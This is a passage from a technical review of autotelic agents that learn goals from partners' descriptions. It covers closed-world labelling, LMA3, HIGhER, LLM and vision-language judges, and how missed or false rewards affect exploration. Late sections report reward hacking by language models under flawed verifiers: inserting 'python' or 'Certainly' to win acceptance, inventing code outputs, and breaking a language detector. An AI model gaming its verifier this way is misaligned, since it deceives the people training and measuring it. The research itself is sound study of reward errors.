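where *H* is the number of choices the listener will make. With *H* = 1, only the mushrooms now in view matter. As *H* grows, the speaker does better to give advice that will be useful elsewhere. A pragmatic listener can use this to infer the value of features that the speaker didn't mention.

In an online experiment, 99 participants gave 2,772 pieces of advice to imaginary tourists, who would visit one visible patch of mushrooms and up to three unknown ones. In unknown patches, a listener who took the advice literally earned an average of 0.79, while one who also inferred how far ahead the adviser was thinking earned 0.94. Most of this gain came from advice that named a mushroom. The gain was smaller for statements about features, which are closer to a partner's descriptions, although they describe what is valuable rather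 than what the agent has achieved.

Such inferences can do harm when the listener is wrong about the speaker. In simulations for *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), Sumers and colleagues paired a speaker who was thinking only about the current patch with a listener who expected general advice. That listener did worse than one who took the words literally. A listener who inferred the speaker's outlook from the advice avoided the problem. The wrong assumption did less damage in the experiment with people, where even a listener who always assumed the longest outlook earned 0.91.

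### How much silence should count

The earlier formula for *q*, the share of real successes among the episodes in which the partner doesn't mention a goal, shows how much the agent can learn from an accurate partner's silence. The table gives *q* for "grasp any living_thing", which the skilled agent achieves in 39% of episodes.

| Partner | Mention rate | Probability of success after silence |
|---|---|---|
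| Exhaustive | 1 | 0% |
| Tries to mention everything but misses one true goal in 20 | 0.95 | 3% |
| Mentions the goal half the time | 0.5 | 24% |
| Picks one of six true sentences at random | 0.17 | 35% |
| Did not watch the episode | 0 | 39% |

Closed-world labelling uses 0% in every row, which is exactly right for the scripted partners in LE2 and IMAGINE and close enough for a person who is trying hard to be complete. It is badly wrong for a casual describer, whose silence barely changes the probability.

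A high mention rate requires a partner who knows what happened, intends to give a complete account, and has few enough possible facts to state them all. In Bonawitz and colleagues' study, the teacher who discovered a function by accident lacked knowledge of the toy, and when the teacher was interrupted, there was no reason to think she had finished. The toy had only four functions, so a full demonstration would have been easy. Playground has 192 sentences, and a partner who is willing to state only three of six true ones will have an average mention rate of one half, however knowledgeable and well-meaning. Shortfalls in the three requirements also compound, so a partner who notices 90% of successes, tries to be complete 90% of the time and then gets through half the list mentions about 40% of what is true.

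An agent can improve all three by extending the earlier yes-or-no question to a short list. After showing its partner the final state, it could ask, "Which of these did I do: grasp a cat, grasp a living thing, grow a plant?" The partner then knows to give a complete answer and has only three sentences to check. If the partner picks only the first two, the agent can treat "grow a plant" as a reasonably safe example of failure.

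## LMA3: a language model that describes and a language model that judges

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LMA3, an agent that extends IMAGINE by replacing the scripted partner with ChatGPT. One prompt has ChatGPT describe what the agent achieved, and a separate prompt has it judge, after every episode, whether the agent achieved each goal on a short list. Omitting a goal from the description therefore doesn't make it a failure example, although the judge can still overlook a success.

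### Two prompts in a kitchen

LMA3 acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen. The agent picks commands such as "slice orange bell pepper", and the game prints a sentence with the result. Each episode lasts 25 steps and starts from the same kitchen. Then:

1. The describer reads the text of the episode and lists up to 10 goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one.
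2. The judge reads the same text and answers yes or no for each goal on a list. The list contains the goals that the describer has just named and the goal that the agent was pursuing. After the first 4,000 episodes, when the agent starts pursuing larger goals made of two to four known ones, the list also includes these subgoals.
3. The agent stores the actions that led to each described goal, keeping only the shortest sequence. It later chooses among the goals that the judge confirmed.

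The describer can leave out the goal that the agent was pursuing, but the judge always checks that goal, so the agent is told whether it succeeded whatever the describer wrote. The agent also never trains the judge, so omissions can't gradually stop the judge from recognising successes, as they did with the reward function in the earlier calculations for IMAGINE.

### What an omission costs

The describer leaves things out by design because the researchers ask it for the most "interesting, impressive, novel or creative" goals. Their prompt includes a sample episode in which the player slices a pepper, roasts an onion, fries a carrot, roasts the pepper and walks into a corridor. One version of the sample answer lists six achievements, including finding an umbrella stand, but omits frying the carrot. An agent that used closed-world labelling and already knew the goal "fry a carrot" would record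 a failure, whereas LMA3 records nothing for that goal.

Closed-world labelling would work very badly in LMA3, which collected about 9,000 distinct goals in 10,000 episodes. Some of these goals differ only in wording, such as "grab" and "pick up". Each episode's description names at most 10 goals, so closed-world labelling would count nearly all the others as failures, including other wordings of the goals just named.

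In LMA3, an omission costs the agent a practice example or, if the goal is new, a discovery. Suppose the describer names a goal with probability *m* when the agent has achieved it, and the judge confirms it with probability *r*. If errors are independent, the probability that the agent discovers the goal within *n* successful episodes is

1 − (1 − *mr*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *m* at one in six and *r* at 0.91, 20 successes give a 96% chance of discovery. If the describer names the goal only once in 200 times, the chance is 9% after 20 successes and 90% after 500. Random omissions therefore mostly delay discovery, but if the describer never uses a certain kind of description, the agent may never discover the goals that need it.

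Colas and colleagues found evidence of such omissions when they tested the agents on 69 goals the researchers had chosen, such as "slice the red apple". They searched each trained agent's stored action sequences with a hand-written program that recognises all 69. This raised the full system's success rate to 98% without any further play. The agents had already achieved nearly all of these goals, but the describer had sometimes written about other things instead. The search could recover these successes because the agents had stored the actions for other goals and the researchers knew what to look for.

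The examples in the prompt also affect what the describer omits. When the researchers replaced simple examples with more elaborate ones, the agents discovered more goals that combined several actions, but goals with category words such as "ingredient" or "container" became only slightly more common. Better examples may therefore not be enough to make a describer regularly use a general term such as "living_thing".

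### The judge's own misses

The researchers measured the judge's errors by comparing its answers with human labels for 100 episodes, 56 of them successes. It missed 9% of the successes (about five episodes) and wrongly accepted 9% of the failures (about four). With so few successes, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 4% to 19%.

This result is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from a version of ChatGPT released in March 2023. The task was also fairly easy to judge, since CookingWorld prints "You roast the white onion with the oven", whereas a robot's camera may show only an onion near an oven.

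The judge could repeatedly miss the same success in this set-up. The kitchen never changes, so repeating the same actions produces the same text, and the researchers set the judge to always give its most likely answer. Asking it again about the same episode would probably produce the same mistake.

The experiments don't show how much these misses would harm a policy trained by reinforcement learning. LMA3 replays stored action sequences, so it doesn't learn to avoid anything when the judge wrongly answers "no". Its scores on the goals it discovered also rely on the same judge, so they include both wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers.

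### HIGhER: an instruction generator with no failure examples

An earlier system, *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019), has a describer but no learned judge. Its agent fetches objects in a grid world, following instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". The environment rewards the agent correctly for picking up the right object. Whenever the agent succeeds, it saves the final state with the instruction, and a network learns from these pairs to write an instruction for a given state.

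After 1,000 successes, the agent begins using this network on failed episodes. If it was supposed to fetch a blue ball but picked up a red key, the network may generate "Fetch a red key", and the agent stores a second copy of the episode as a success for that instruction. The network's accuracy was below 20% at first and reached 78% after five million steps. By then the agent performed nearly as well as one that used a perfect program to relabel its failed episodes, while an agent without relabelling hardly learned.

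Mistakes in the new instructions did surprisingly little harm. In a separate test, Cideron and colleagues gave each of an instruction's four attributes a 50% chance of being swapped for another. Only about one instruction in 16 would be entirely correct, yet the agent did 80% as well as with perfect instructions.

HIGhER's generator trains only on successful episodes. Cideron and colleagues note that failed episodes provide mismatched pairs of state and instruction, but they don't train the generator on these pairs. The policy still learns from failures, because the agent also keeps each failed episode with its original instruction and the environment's reward of zero. An autotelic agent has no such outside reward, and HIGhER's generator would be a poor replacement for it.

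A generator divides its probability among all the sentences it could write. Suppose it learns from a partner who picks one of the five true *grasp* sentences at random when the agent holds a red cat. A perfect generator would give each sentence a probability of 0.2. If the agent used these probabilities as a reward function with a threshold of 0.5, it would miss the reward for all five goals. A lower threshold would fix this case, but a sentence that the partner rarely uses would still score close to zero, much as it does under closed-world labelling.

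Cideron and colleagues also point out that the generator can't produce instructions such as "Do not pick the red ball" or "Pick the red ball or the blue key". It describes one outcome at a time, and a single outcome doesn't show which others would have been acceptable. They suggest training it on several episodes that share a goal.

### Relabelling with a vision-language model

In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) used Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images, to describe what a simulated agent had picked up. The agent could already lift objects but had not learned their names. It lifted objects in about 10,000 episodes, and Flamingo answered "What is this object?" for the last image of each. The agent then learned by imitating these episodes, as if Flamingo's answer had been the instruction for each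 one.

Only 54.7% of the answers contained the right name, but the retrained agent lifted the requested object 64.4% of the time, up from 7.1%. With correct labels throughout, it reached 97.9%. When the researchers added 32 worked examples to the prompt, 77.2% of the answers were right, yet the agent's success rate fell to 52.9%.

Flamingo's wrong answers explain this. Without examples, they were often irrelevant, such as "a ping pong paddle" for a racket. These labels leave out the word the agent needs, but they don't attach it to the wrong object. With examples, Flamingo tended to guess another name from the list, so some episodes labelled "car" showed something else.

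Sumers and colleagues then discarded the half of the labels that Flamingo was least confident in. With the worked examples, this raised the agent's success rate from 52.9% to 78.6%. It helped because the agent learned nothing from the episodes whose labels were discarded. Under closed-world labelling, discarding those labels would have created thousands of new false negatives.

The researchers could also reduce omissions by asking about one property at a time, since a single open-ended caption might mention only an object's name or only its colour. They relabelled the same episodes once for name and once for colour, and the resulting agents succeeded at 83.0% of the name instructions and 80.6% of the colour instructions.

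This design has no way to evaluate new attempts. If the agent is given "Lift a car" and picks up a pear, nothing in its training data marks this as a mistake. The new episode could at most become another example of lifting a pear. The simulator could check the attempts in the experiments, but the agent itself would need a judge to determine whether it had mastered "Lift a car".

### Bringing failures back

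Recent hindsight systems often add explicit judgements of failure. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed attempts at web and tool-use tasks. One language model writes a goal that the attempt did achieve, and a different model checks it. The attempt then serves as an example of success at the new goal, and a further comparison trains the agent to treat the new goal as a better fit for the attempt than the original, failed one. A small model trained only on attempts that had succeeded from the start completed 17.8% of unseen web tasks. Adding the relabelled attempts raised this to 24.0%, and adding the comparison raised it to 26.5%, so in this case the relabelled successes contributed more than the known failures.

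*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes an agent that writes notes about its past attempts for later use. After relabelling, about a third of the attempts still count as failures, and the researchers value these for preventing overconfidence.

The robot system in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* divides the work much as LMA3 does. When fewer than 80% of the attempts in a group succeed, a vision-language model watches one failed attempt and writes a single instruction that the robot did carry out in it, or answers "Nothing". A second query then judges every attempt in the group against that instruction. Each attempt earns 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for "unsure".

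The description leaves out nearly everything the robot did, but the zeros come from watching the other attempts, not from what the description omits. The "unsure" option also stops an unclear success from counting as a complete failure. Removing either "Nothing" or "unsure" reduced the benefit of relabelling. The researchers didn't report how many successes the judge missed.

A judge that needs less computation can introduce a different kind of omission. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose several instructions for each episode of Craftax, a survival game. The system decides whether the agent has followed an instruction by turning the instruction and each step of the episode into lists of numbers and checking how similar they are. This probably misses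 some goals that take several steps, because no single step resembles the whole instruction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed instructions can be inaccurate, and they add others generated by fixed rules.

### How many successes newer judges miss

*AgentHER* gives enough detail to estimate how many valid relabels its checks reject. Three people reviewed 200 relabelled web attempts. Of those that passed both models, 97.1% were valid, but so were 38.7% of the 31 that the first model rejected. If all these counts come from the same 200 attempts, as the totals suggest, about 171 were valid. The first model accepted around 93% of these, and both models accepted about 78%. The second check made the accepted examples more reliable but discarded many good ones. This is a reasonable trade for Ding, because a rejected relabel is just dropped, but it would do more harm if each rejection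 became a zero reward.

Judges can do much worse on long records. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) collects web-agent attempts that experts have labelled as successful or not. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested recent judges on shortened records of these attempts. When judges based on text-generating language models called an attempt a success, they were right 77–89% of the time, but they recognised only 35–65% of the actual successes.

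| Judge | Real successes tested | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Colas and colleagues, ChatGPT, 2023 | 56 text-game episodes | 91% |
| *VLAW*, direct yes-or-no answers, 2026 | 22 robot videos | 68% |
| Ding, two models together, 2026 | about 171 relabelled web attempts | about 78% |
| Subramanian, text-generating judges, 2026 | web attempts from *AgentRewardBench* | 35–65% |

The newer tests are harder, and shortening a record can remove the step that proves success, so the table doesn't show that judges have become worse since 2023.

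Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, examined why judges miss successes. They collected 931 attempts by phone-operating agents, 492 of which people had labelled as successes, and tested several ways of prompting a judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, at least four of five existing methods missed each of 30 successes. In 12 of these cases, the judges relied too heavily on the last screenshot and overlooked that the agent had finished the task earlier. In nine they didn't recognise an unusual but valid result, and in seven the change wasn't visible on the screen.

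More screenshots can help the judge with tasks finished midway, but they can't show a change that never appears on the screen. The judge would have to inspect the phone's settings or files to detect such a change.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the opposite weakness. With this model, at least four methods missed only seven successes but wrongly accepted 71 failures. *FailBench* likewise reports that vision-language models tend to label ambiguous robot videos as successes. They judge well when an object visibly moves, but no model did much better than guessing on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts.

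The same model can make both errors on one task. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave only 2 points out of 5 to an attempt in which a robot pulled a drawer open, and full marks to another in which the drawer stayed shut.

### Why not ask about every goal?

A judge could in principle make up for the describer's omissions if the agent asked it about every known goal after every episode, but this would have been expensive in 2023. Colas and colleagues checked only a few goals per episode, and their experiments still used about 550,000 calls to ChatGPT, which cost roughly $4,400.

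That obstacle is shrinking. Subramanian also tested "decision models", which read a text once and return a probability for each of many questions about it, so extra questions add little computation. The best matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning at choosing the better of two answers. On long inputs, however, even the strongest were 10–12 percentage points behind it, and an episode's record can be long.

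False positives are the harder problem. Suppose LMA3 knows 9,000 goals, an episode achieves 50 of them, and the judge checks them all. With the error rates from 2023, the judge would correctly accept about 45 goals and wrongly accept about 800. Its real error rate on far-fetched goals is probably much lower, but even at 1% the agent would get about 90 undeserved rewards, twice the number of deserved ones. The describer's short list avoids most of these errors because the goals on it are usually true. In Playground, where about six of 192 sentences might be true, the same 1% would produce only about two undeserved rewards per episode, so checking every goal would be much more practical.

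## What missed rewards do to exploration

When LMA3's judge missed a success, the error did the agent little harm, but such errors can do more harm to an agent that trains a policy on its rewards. The amount of harm depends largely on whether the reward function misses successes at random or misses the same ones every time.

### Random misses cause delay

Let *p* be the probability that the agent achieves a goal in an episode. Let β be the miss rate, the probability that the reward function returns zero when the agent has achieved the goal. If the misses are random, the average reward per episode is

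(1 − β)*p*.

A policy that succeeds twice as often still earns twice as much reward on average, so the agent can still tell which of two policies is better, but it needs more episodes to do so. If the agent succeeds in 1% of episodes (*p* = 0.01) and no rewards are missed, the first reward takes 100 episodes on average. If 80% of successes go unrewarded (β = 0.8), it takes 500, and the chance of getting any reward in the first 200 episodes drops from 87% to 33%.

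False positives change the picture. If a failed episode earns a reward with probability α, the average reward becomes

(1 − β)*p* + α(1 − *p*) = α + (1 − α − β)*p*.

The first α is the same for every policy, so it doesn't help the agent compare them. The part that depends on success is multiplied by 1 − α − β. Better policies still earn more as long as α and β add up to less than 1, but the difference can be hard to detect when success is rare. The last column of the table assumes that the agent misses 80% of its rewards and that 1% of failures are rewarded.

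| Probability of success | Average wait for a deserved reward, no misses | Average wait, 80% missed | Share of rewards that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 episodes | 500 episodes | 17% |
| 0.1 | 10 episodes | 50 episodes | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2 episodes | 10 episodes | 95% |

At a success rate of 1%, about five rewards in six are undeserved. Doubling that success rate would raise the average reward by only 16%.

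The same factor appears in research on language models, where a program called a verifier marks each answer right or wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a common training method in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. They write *J* for 1 − α − β, and their equation for the share *b* of wrong attempts is

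d*b*/d*t* = −*k*(*J*/σ) *b*²(1 − *b*)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and *k* sets the learning speed. When *J* is positive, wrong attempts eventually disappear, and noise affects only how long this takes. When *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and when it is negative, training makes the model worse. Their experiments on Python programming showed the same switch at zero.

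By this equation, missing 80% of rewards at a 1% success rate slows learning to about 45% of its normal speed. The speed stays above 20% because the method divides rewards by their spread, so rare rewards count for more. Misses also slow the final stage of training, making the share of wrong attempts fall in proportion to 1/*t* instead of 1/*t*². The equation gives no change if the model never succeeds (*b* = 1) or if the verifier rejects every attempt.

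### Why a trained reward function is worse

Random misses average out over repeated successes. Even if each success has an 80% chance of going unrewarded (β = 0.8), the chance that 20 successes all go unrewarded is about 1%. But a trained classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so if it misses a success once, it will miss every identical success until further training changes it.

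Missed rewards can reverse the ranking of policies when they affect some objects more than others. Suppose the goal is "grasp any living_thing", and the agent manages to grasp a rose in 90% of attempts and a cat in 50%. If the reward function misses half of all successes at random, roses earn an average of 0.45 per attempt and cats 0.25, so the agent correctly prefers roses. If the reward function instead rewards every successful cat grasp and no rose grasps, cats earn 0.5 and roses nothing, so the agent will learn to grasp cats. It then achieves the goal in 50% of attempts instead of 90%, and it stops practising on roses.

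Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, observed this kind of drift in language models. They trained two models on sums with several decimal numbers and added deliberate errors to the verifier. With a perfect verifier, both models improved from about 20% correct answers to about 90%. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it missed nearly all successes. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other, OLMo, repeated English words in a way that caused errors in the program used to detect the language. Both models eventually found a way to give correct answers that the verifier accepted, but training took longer.

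These models could escape because some correct answers still earned a reward. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, the model has nothing to learn from in that subject. An autotelic agent has the same problem when all its successes at a goal score below the threshold, as in the earlier calculation for "grasp any living_thing". The agent could not regain the reward by changing how it grasps.

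### Four routes to lost exploration

An autotelic agent also chooses what to practise, so missing information about one success can affect what it attempts next. LE2's published design, for example, includes four places where this could happen.

Incomplete descriptions slow the growth of LE2's list of goals, because a sentence joins the list only when the partner states it. If the agent achieves a goal in 1% of episodes and the partner mentions one in six of those successes, the goal takes 600 episodes on average to join the list, compared with 100 for an exhaustive partner. Until then, the agent can't pursue it on purpose. This could also delay harder goals, because Lair and colleagues designed the agent to discover them while practising easier ones. An agent that doesn't practise grasping the magnetic stick will rarely move the magnet.

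The LMA3 experiments showed that an agent can achieve goals without discovering them. The effect on harder goals is inferred, and it may be modest when the agent knows many similar goals. When Colas and colleagues reduced the share of test goals that IMAGINE could imagine, it still explored significantly more than an agent without imagination.

Missed rewards also weaken hindsight relabelling, because LE2 uses its reward function to find which known goals a stored step satisfies. If ten stored episodes contain a success and the reward function recognises only two of them, only those two can provide a reward. The agent may also replay the other eight with a reward of zero, which would teach the policy to avoid actions that worked.

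Some evidence supports this link between the reward function and the policy. In one run shown by Lair and colleagues, the agent learned to move the magnet to the bottom right, and its policy improved soon after its reward function did. This fits the explanation, but they did not count the successes that relabelling missed, and their partner's descriptions were complete. The loss from incomplete descriptions is therefore still a deduction.

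A learning-progress score could make things worse by making a mastered goal look like a hopeless one. LE2 regularly tests itself on its goals and measures how much its success rate on each has changed. When it replays old experience, it favours the goals with the largest changes. It presumably uses its learned reward function for these tests, since it has no other source of reward. Suppose its true success rate on one goal rises from 20% to 60%, but it misses 80% of the rewards. It will measure a rise from 4% to 12%, or 8 percentage points. A goal with no missed rewards will look more promising if its success rate rises from 20% to 30%, because that is a rise of 10 points.

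If the reward function misses every success, the measured success rate stays at zero, as it would for an impossible goal. LE2 makes 20% of its goal choices at random, so with 51 goals, a goal with no measured progress would get about 0.4% of the choices, compared with 2% if all goals were chosen equally often. The real share could be lower, because LE2 looks for candidates among the goals that its reward function recognises.

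The score also ignores the direction of change. If wrong labels gradually stop the reward function from recognising a mastered goal, the measured success rate might fall from 90% to zero. Because this change is large, the agent would favour the goal for a while, then neglect it once the rate settled at zero. All of these effects on learning progress are deduced from the design, and no experiment has tested them.

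On its own, LE2's rarity score would have the opposite effect, drawing the agent towards under-described goals. The score is one divided by the number of times the partner has described a goal, so a goal that the partner seldom mentions gets a high score even if the agent achieves it often. But LE2 multiplies the score by how often the partner has recently described the goal, and the two effects can cancel out.

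Suppose the agent has achieved each of two goals 200 times and currently succeeds at each in half of its attempts. The partner always mentions the first goal but mentions the second only one time in five. The rarity scores are then 1/200 and 1/40, and the recent description rates are 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying rarity by description rate gives 0.0025 for both, so the agent gives the two goals equal priority.

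The balance fails if the mention rate changes. A partner might describe a new skill every time at first, then take it for granted and mention it only one time in five. The count of earlier descriptions would keep the rarity score low while the recent description rate dropped, so their product would fall to about a fifth of its previous value and the agent would pursue the goal less. LE2's partner never changed its habits this way, so this too is a deduction.

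### Undeserved rewards did more harm in games

Experiments with games suggest that false positives are the more serious error. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to follow written instructions in three simulated worlds with rare rewards, including the Atari adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. A vision-language model compared the agent's behaviour with the current instruction and added a reward to the game's own, which was higher when the two seemed more similar.

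Adding a vision-language reward often made agents perform worse. In Minigrid, where the agent had to visit objects in a set order, an agent with only the game's reward scored 24.9. A bonus for finding unfamiliar situations raised this to 55.5, while two versions of the vision-language reward lowered it to 12.4 and 19.4. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with simulated reward functions that had access to the game's internal state. One failed to reward some of the subgoals in the instructions. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a small one-off reward at wrong locations. These false rewards lowered the agent's score more than the missed ones did. But the researchers set missed rewards as a percentage of subgoals and false rewards as a percentage of the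 map. A fifth of the map may contain many more opportunities for error than a fifth of the subgoals, so the comparison doesn't show that one false reward is worse than one missed reward.

Another test used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The learning score in the table is higher when the agent collects more total reward during training.

| Rewards besides the game's own | Reached the exit | Learning score |
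|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | none succeeded |
| Novelty bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.287 |
| Novelty bonus and correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| Novelty bonus and instruction rewards, with small rewards near the right places | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Novelty bonus and instruction rewards, available in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only a novelty bonus as one that misses every instruction reward. It always reached the exit, so missing them all did less harm than either kind of false positive. It also found a shortcut, jumping straight to a rope instead of taking the route in the instructions.

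But the same table supports a different conclusion for agents without a novelty bonus, which always reached the exit with correct instruction rewards and never without them. An autotelic agent that gets all its rewards from a learned classifier is closer to those agents. If the classifier missed every reward, the agent would have nothing to learn from, whereas the agents in these experiments always had the game's reward and usually a bonus for exploring.

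Huang and colleagues' theoretical argument also depends on this extra source of reward. They show that rewards that are too low add a limited error to the game's own reward, whereas rewards that are too high can lead the agent to overrated states, where it collects more undeserved rewards. They acknowledge that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives, because a reward for partial success can sometimes help an agent explore.

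The remedy deliberately allows more missed rewards. It gives a reward once, when the similarity score exceeds a threshold that about 90% of known matches pass, and it reduces rewards that occur too often. In Minigrid, this raised one agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5, and adding the novelty bonus raised it to 57.7. In Montezuma's Revenge, the remedy alone raised the score only from 0.142 to 0.162, but with the novelty bonus it reached 0.267. A strict reward function seems to work best when the agent has another incentive to explore.

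### What verifiers miss in language-model training

Verifiers for mathematics often make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers because of their wording or format. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based verifier had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. When they trained models on difficult problems, the verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of all answers.

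Early in training, the verifier found no correct answer to 50% of the problems, but the model had actually failed to solve only 35%. It had therefore solved about three in ten of the problems that appeared unsolved. These misses are especially harmful because the model learns by comparing its attempts at a problem, so it learns nothing when every attempt gets a zero.

Xu and colleagues then had a small language model recheck the rejected answers. This raised average scores on four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the gain came from a test designed to have hard-to-verify answers, where scores rose by about 10 and 6 percentage points. On the other three tests, the average gains were about 0.2 and 1.6 points. The models were also trained on problems where the verifier was known to make mistakes, so the benefit would probably be smaller on a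 typical set.

Later experiments compare the two errors more directly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. It reports that, at the same *J* of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' programming model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were missed rewards and 14.6 when most were false positives. The model scored 20.8 with a perfect verifier. False positives did more harm, but that difference was much smaller than the loss from either kind of error.

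The difference can be far larger when the model learns to trigger a false positive. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model began writing code with invented outputs, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a perfect verifier. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sensible reasoning and reached 64.3%. In another run, the verifier accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers, and learning stalled because almost every attempt earned the same reward.

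False positives don't always have this effect. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, incomplete tests of computer programs raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but changed performance on new problems by only 0.20. The model hadn't learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier makes mistakes than on whether the model can find and repeat the mistakes that earn a reward.

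Random reward errors in both directions can do little harm. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so this tolerance depends on the model.

Missed rewards may matter most for difficult tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier without access to the correct answers rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If an agent's reward function behaved similarly, a hard goal with a 1% success rate would take 196 episodes on average to earn its first reward, instead of 100. For an easy goal with a 50% success rate, the delay would be negligible. The agent would therefore miss rewards mostly on goals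 it can barely achieve, where exploration depends on them.

Checking a small share of rejections can help correct for missed rewards. Cai and colleagues estimated the miss rate during training by sending about 10% of a verifier's rejections to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting for the estimated rate raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the first verifier rejected answers in certain formats. With ordinary verifiers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. An agent could also estimate its miss rate by asking a partner about cases where it gave itself zero reward, although a single overall rate would hide large differences between goals.

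### Which error matters more for an autotelic agent

Lee and colleagues write that, for robots, rewarding failures (false positives) can reinforce the wrong behaviour, while giving successes too little reward weakens the learning signal. Learning the wrong behaviour is usually worse than learning slowly, so false positives are the greater danger when the agent can easily trigger them, the reward function doesn't change, and the agent has some other reason to explore. All three conditions held in Huang and colleagues' main experiments with false positives.

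Missed rewards become the greater danger when success is rare, the reward function rejects every way of achieving a goal, and the agent has no other reward. An LE2 or IMAGINE agent with an incomplete partner is closer to this situation, at least for goals that the partner mentions only occasionally.

The language-model results apply only partly to exploring agents. The models in Egashira and colleagues' experiments already succeeded about one time in five, while an agent exploring a new world may succeed one time in a thousand. Missed rewards can also change an autotelic agent's choice of goals as well as its policy, whereas a verifier doesn't choose which problems a language model practises. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors in long tasks where a model acts as an agent, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used Qwen models.

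Errors also differ in how they persist. The verifiers in most of these experiments stay fixed, but IMAGINE keeps training its reward function on what its partner says. If the reward function rewards the agent for "grasp any cat" when it is only standing next to one, the agent will stand next to cats more often. The partner will not say that the agent grasped a cat, so closed-world labelling will add correct examples of failure. Training on these examples should eventually remove the undeserved reward.

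When the partner's descriptions are incomplete, closed-world labelling tends to correct false positives but preserve missed rewards. Each time the agent grasps a rose and the partner doesn't describe it as "grasp any living_thing", the agent gets another wrong example of failure, which makes the missed reward harder to fix. The agent also has less reason to grasp roses, so the partner gets fewer chances to supply the missing description.

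This deduction calls for caution, because AGILE's undeserved rewards kept increasing when too many successes remained among the failure examples. The difference may be due to AGILE's positive examples, which came from a separate dataset. If the deduction holds for agents with partners, a novelty bonus would be particularly useful. The agent would keep visiting states that its reward function has stopped rewarding, which would give the partner more chances to describe them.
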